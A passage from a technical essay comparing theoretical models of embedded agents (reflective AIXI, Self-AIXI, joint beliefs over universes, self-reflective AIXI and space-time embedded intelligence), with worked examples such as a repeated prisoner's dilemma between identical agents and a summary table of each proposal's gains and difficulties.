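An oracle can consistently answer questions about the output probabilities of machines that query it, provided it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can do this for all machines at once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returns yes, the machine outputs 0, and if the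 oracle always returns no, it outputs 1, so both answers are false. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

A machine that queries the oracle at many values of p can calculate another machine's probabilities to any precision, which is enough to calculate the expected rewards of different actions. An agent that plans over all machines with access to the oracle can therefore be such a machine itself, and its candidate worlds include ones that contain it. This agent is called reflective AIXI, and the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem uses the same idea. The agent's learning problem becomes realizable, so there is no longer a reason to treat its actions as an adversary's.

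Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach and point out that a computation can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. They think its main fault is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own program. Meulemans and colleagues add that if a machine might compute forever without producing an output, the oracle can arbitrarily assign the probability of this to the output 0 or the output 1. The agent's predictions still converge on the truth, but its mixture includes probabilities unrelated to any program's behaviour.

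### Not knowing one's own policy

Reflective AIXI can reason about copies of itself, but it still assumes that it will carry out whatever it plans. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops this assumption. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, ζ, which it uses to predict its own actions. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ will choose all its later actions.

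Such a forecast matters in the coin game that costs 0.6 to play, because the agent should pay only if it is unlikely to press the wrong button later. AIXI would assume that it will never press the wrong button, while Self-AIXI estimates the probability from its record of past actions.

An agent that plans only one step ahead can eventually act as if it were planning many steps ahead. At first, the agent improves on ζ by one step of planning. Once ζ has learned to predict those improved choices, another one-step improvement amounts to two steps of planning, and so on. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI.

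One condition is that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues give no example of a policy class that satisfies this, but Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide one. Another condition limits how badly the agent may underestimate its future after an action it wouldn't normally take. Meulemans and colleagues find that mixtures with Solomonoff's simplicity prior don't satisfy it.

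*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows what can happen without the second condition. An agent that swims well wants to get from one island to another, but after jumping in it could choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.9 and drowning 0. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to swimming once it is in the water, jumping has an expected value of only 0.8, so it stays. It would certainly have swum, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

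AIXI would jump, because it plans both actions together and assumes it will carry them out. That assumption is wrong when something can interfere with its actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that forecasts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

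### Beliefs over whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its sensations, so neither can teach it about the other. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents have beliefs over universes, each of which, λ, gives probabilities to everything the agent does and everything it senses. The mixture of universes, ρ, splits into two parts:

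- the self-model, ρ(a | h), gives the probability of the agent's next action after history h;
- the environment model, ρ(o | h, a), gives the probability of the next sensation after that history and action.

The two candidates for the broken button are universes in this sense. After a toss and a reading of 1, the self-model assigns a probability of 0.5 to holding, and the environment model assigns a probability of 0.644 to another 1 after a hold.

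The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. This model must be defined even for actions the agent would never take, so ρ must give every history a positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, both about its own actions and about other agents' behaviour, including their predictions about it. This assumption is harder to satisfy than the one for environments, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior. If that policy is missing from the candidates, adding it changes the prior, which can change the best policy to another that is also missing. The set of candidates must therefore already contain the agents that reason with it.

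Meulemans and colleagues build such a set with reflective oracles, and another with an oracle they designed. The second oracle answers questions directly about the mixture's predictions and never assigns missing probability to an output. But it requires all agents to share the same prior, and each agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The main example of what these beliefs change is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. In each round, an agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. Each agent cares only about the current round. An agent therefore gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, and 2 more if the other cooperates than if the other defects.

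Each agent starts with a probability α that the other has the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a separate draw from the same prior. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability that the other cooperates by the probability that they have the same policy. Cooperating is therefore better once the probability that they have the same policy exceeds 0.5.

Suppose α is 0.1 and, if the other player also defects, a policy drawn from the prior has a probability of 0.5 of defecting in the first round, 0.2 of defecting in both of the first two, and 0.1 of defecting in all of the first three.

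| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 0.36 | defect |
| 3 | 0.53 | cooperate |

Since the agents really are identical, they switch to cooperating in the same round and cooperate from then on. If the prior had given at least 1/9 weight to policies that defect forever against a defector, the probability that the other agent is a copy would never have passed 0.5, and both would have defected forever.

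Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a high α, because a description of a universe with two identical agents needs to include their program only once. The shorter description can also help prediction. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment consists of a second copy of that policy and 100 bits of rules. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error is about 2,100 bits with separate simplicity priors for policies and environments, compared with about 1,100 with a joint prior. These are only limits, and Meulemans and colleagues note that some joint priors give the same predictions as separate ones.

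An agent that keeps itself out of its beliefs can also learn to cooperate here. Meulemans and colleagues give prior weight α to a candidate environment that repeats the agent's action. The agent then cooperates under the same condition, but falsely believes that its choice *causes* the other player's. Any environment model ρ(o | h, a) could serve as the single environment of an ordinary agent. For planning, then, P(o ‖ a) can hold all the probabilities that the beliefs over universes supply, but it loses the explanation of where those probabilities come from.

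Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games where the players see one another's actions, their agents reach a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what will happen are arbitrarily close to the truth. In more general settings, where agents also have to learn about their rewards, such an equilibrium guarantees very little, because for any environment and any deterministic policies, however poor, there are beliefs that make each policy optimal and that the agents' experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent does.

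### When one good step at a time is enough

Meulemans et al. and Wyeth both let the agent treat its present action as evidence. Wyeth's agent, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle and a single mixture over the whole sequence of actions and sensations. It looks one step ahead, choosing the action a that maximises expected future reward given the history h and a. It predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

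These choices match ordinary planning if the agent correctly predicts what it would do after every history, including those it will never reach. In the coin game without a fee, an agent that correctly predicts its second action gives the first toss a value of 0.65, the same value that an agent planning both actions at once gives it.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with a high degree of self-trust earns close to the best possible total reward. The theorem assumes that the true environment is deterministic and that the agent is nearly certain its history comes from that environment combined with its own policy. But Wyeth later added a note to the post that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof fails because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

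In the two-islands example, an agent that stays on its island does exactly what its hypothesis about itself predicts, so it can be almost certain of that hypothesis. But the hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so it makes no prediction about what would follow a jump. The agent's predictions about the outcome of a jump come entirely from its remaining hypotheses, and if those predict that the agent would sink, it stays. This is the five-and-ten problem again. The small probabilities in the mixture prevent a division by zero, but they don't ensure that the resulting ratio is right.

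Wyeth also finds that, with reflective oracles, joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. This is because each mixture contains a hypothesis that imitates the other mixture, much as an environment that repeats the agent's actions can imitate a copy. In Wyeth's view, the choice between them mainly sets the agent's starting bias. With either kind of beliefs, the agent can learn to predict as if it were embedded or as if it weren't.

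### Letting the environment compute the agent

In all these proposals, the agent's calculations happen outside the environment, which can't alter them except through the agent's sensations. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes this separation in two stages. First, it puts the agent's program and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one it will actually have, so a power surge or a magnet can change any part of the program or memory. A separate machine still runs the program until the second stage, when the environment runs it instead.

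Actions and sensations then disappear from the equations. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and ρ the probabilities by which the world develops. The value of the course of events so far is:

V(π_1, …, π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1, …, π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1, …, π_t) + V(π_1, …, π_t)]

The sum runs over possible contents π_t, u is the utility of what has happened, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. Among programs up to some maximum length, the best agent is the initial program π_1 that leads to the highest value.

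Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". Its utility is 1 as long as the heart survives, but moving patterns from outside the square can destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. To survive, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and avoid danger, and it may drift far from its original cells. After the first step, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish.

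This approach goes furthest in making the agent part of the world, but it changes whose beliefs the function represents. In double-bar notation, only the initial program π_1 remains to the right of the bar, and the programmer supplies it. Orseau and Ring say that only those who write the first program genuinely choose, but they add that programmers are part of the environment as well. Emmy's question about what it means to choose therefore applies to the programmer too. The function ρ also represents the beliefs of whoever evaluates the agent, since the agent needn't represent ρ or u. Orseau and Ring admit that people know far too little about ρ for the actual universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

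### What each proposal buys

| Proposal | Gain | Main assumption | Unsolved difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | learns about the world from its own actions | it can predict its sensations even though no candidate describes how it acts | environments with chance, and the effect of its own choices on what it learns |
| Reflective AIXI | can consider worlds that contain agents like itself | an oracle that no computer could contain | improving its own program |
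| Self-AIXI | forecasts its own behaviour | its true policy is among its candidates | undervaluing actions it hasn't tried |
| Beliefs over universes (Meulemans and colleagues) | predicts itself and others consistently, and can cooperate with copies | the true universe has positive weight | false beliefs that experience never tests |
| Self-reflective AIXI (Wyeth) | can learn that something interferes with its actions | self-trust, if it is to match ordinary planning | no valid proof that self-trust is enough |
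| Space-time embedding (Orseau and Ring) | the world can run, alter or destroy the agent | a known ρ and someone to choose the first program | guiding the agent's own choices |

The beliefs over universes come closest to a single function that includes the agent and still guides its choices. But to choose, the agent has to extract a function from actions to sensations, ρ(o | h, a), and either set its self-model aside or use it only to forecast later steps. Joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI do the same. Including the agent therefore changes the probabilities in P(o ‖ a), sometimes for good reasons, but the agent still needs P(o ‖ a) to choose. The extracted function is also least reliable for actions the agent is sure it won't take. A κ that describes the world separately from the agent still gives definite probabilities for those actions.

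None of these theories describes how an agent smaller than its world should form beliefs. Orseau and Ring limit the agent to the computing power its environment provides, but they rely on a search for the best program to find a way to reason within that limit. The AIXI variants have more computing power than any physical machine, so they have no use for a calculator or scratch paper. This is one reason Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how an agent should reason with limited resources.
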